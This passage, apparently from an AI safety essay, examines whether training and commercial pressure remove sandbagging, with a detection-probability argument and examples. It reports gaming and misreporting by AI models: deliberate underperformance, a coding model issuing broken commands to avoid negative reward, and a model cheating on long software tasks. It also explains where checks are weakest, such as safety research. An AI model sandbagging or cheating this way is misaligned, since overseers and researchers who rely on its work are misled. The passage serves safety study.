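Developers might not need to detect sandbagging if training removes it. In reinforcement learning, a model that deliberately did poor work would lose reward until it stopped. Commercial pressure should also discourage sandbagging, because customers can switch to a competitor and developers retrain models that lag behind.

The strength of this pressure depends on how well someone can check the work. If a grader recognises deliberately poor work with probability v and then reduces its reward by r, underperforming lowers the model's reward by v × r on average. For a program that automated tests can check, v may be close to 1. For a judgment about which experiment to run next, v might be 0.05, which would make the pressure about 20 times weaker. If v is zero, good and poor work earn the same reward, so training does not favour good work.

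Anthropic makes roughly this argument about Opus 4.6. It trained the model to do well on mathematics and software engineering, so it thinks the model is unlikely to be able to sandbag on tests of those skills. It expects some of the benefit to carry over to safety research that involves running experiments, but considers this weak protection because it doesn't train models directly to do well on safety research.

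The auditing games offer some support for both parts of this view. Training on a correct answer from the relevant test removed the underperformance, while training on other tests, where the models had not been sandbagging, did not. The games used only a small amount of training, and a developer's full programme might carry over better from one kind of test to another. The underperformance was also artificial, and models that sandbagged for their own reasons might respond differently. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that honest effort on coding tests guarantees honest effort elsewhere.

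Training can also create underperformance when the reward measures the wrong thing. Cursor's Composer model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Heavy training on checkable tasks doesn't always produce honest work on them either. METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its attempts at one set of long software tasks, probably more than twice as often as Opus 4.5, though METR says the comparison was not rigorous.

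Commercial pressure is probably weaker than training. When Google made its search results worse by about as much as it hoped to improve them in a year, it lost only about 1% of usage, even though search users can at least see bad results. Business customers who compare several models on their own coding tasks exert more pressure, but mainly on coding. Few customers buy a model to do safety research, so a developer would lose little revenue if the model did that work badly.

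Good training scores and satisfied users are also not independent evidence. If graders couldn't tell during training that a research conclusion was wrong, the researchers who later rely on the model may not be able to tell either.
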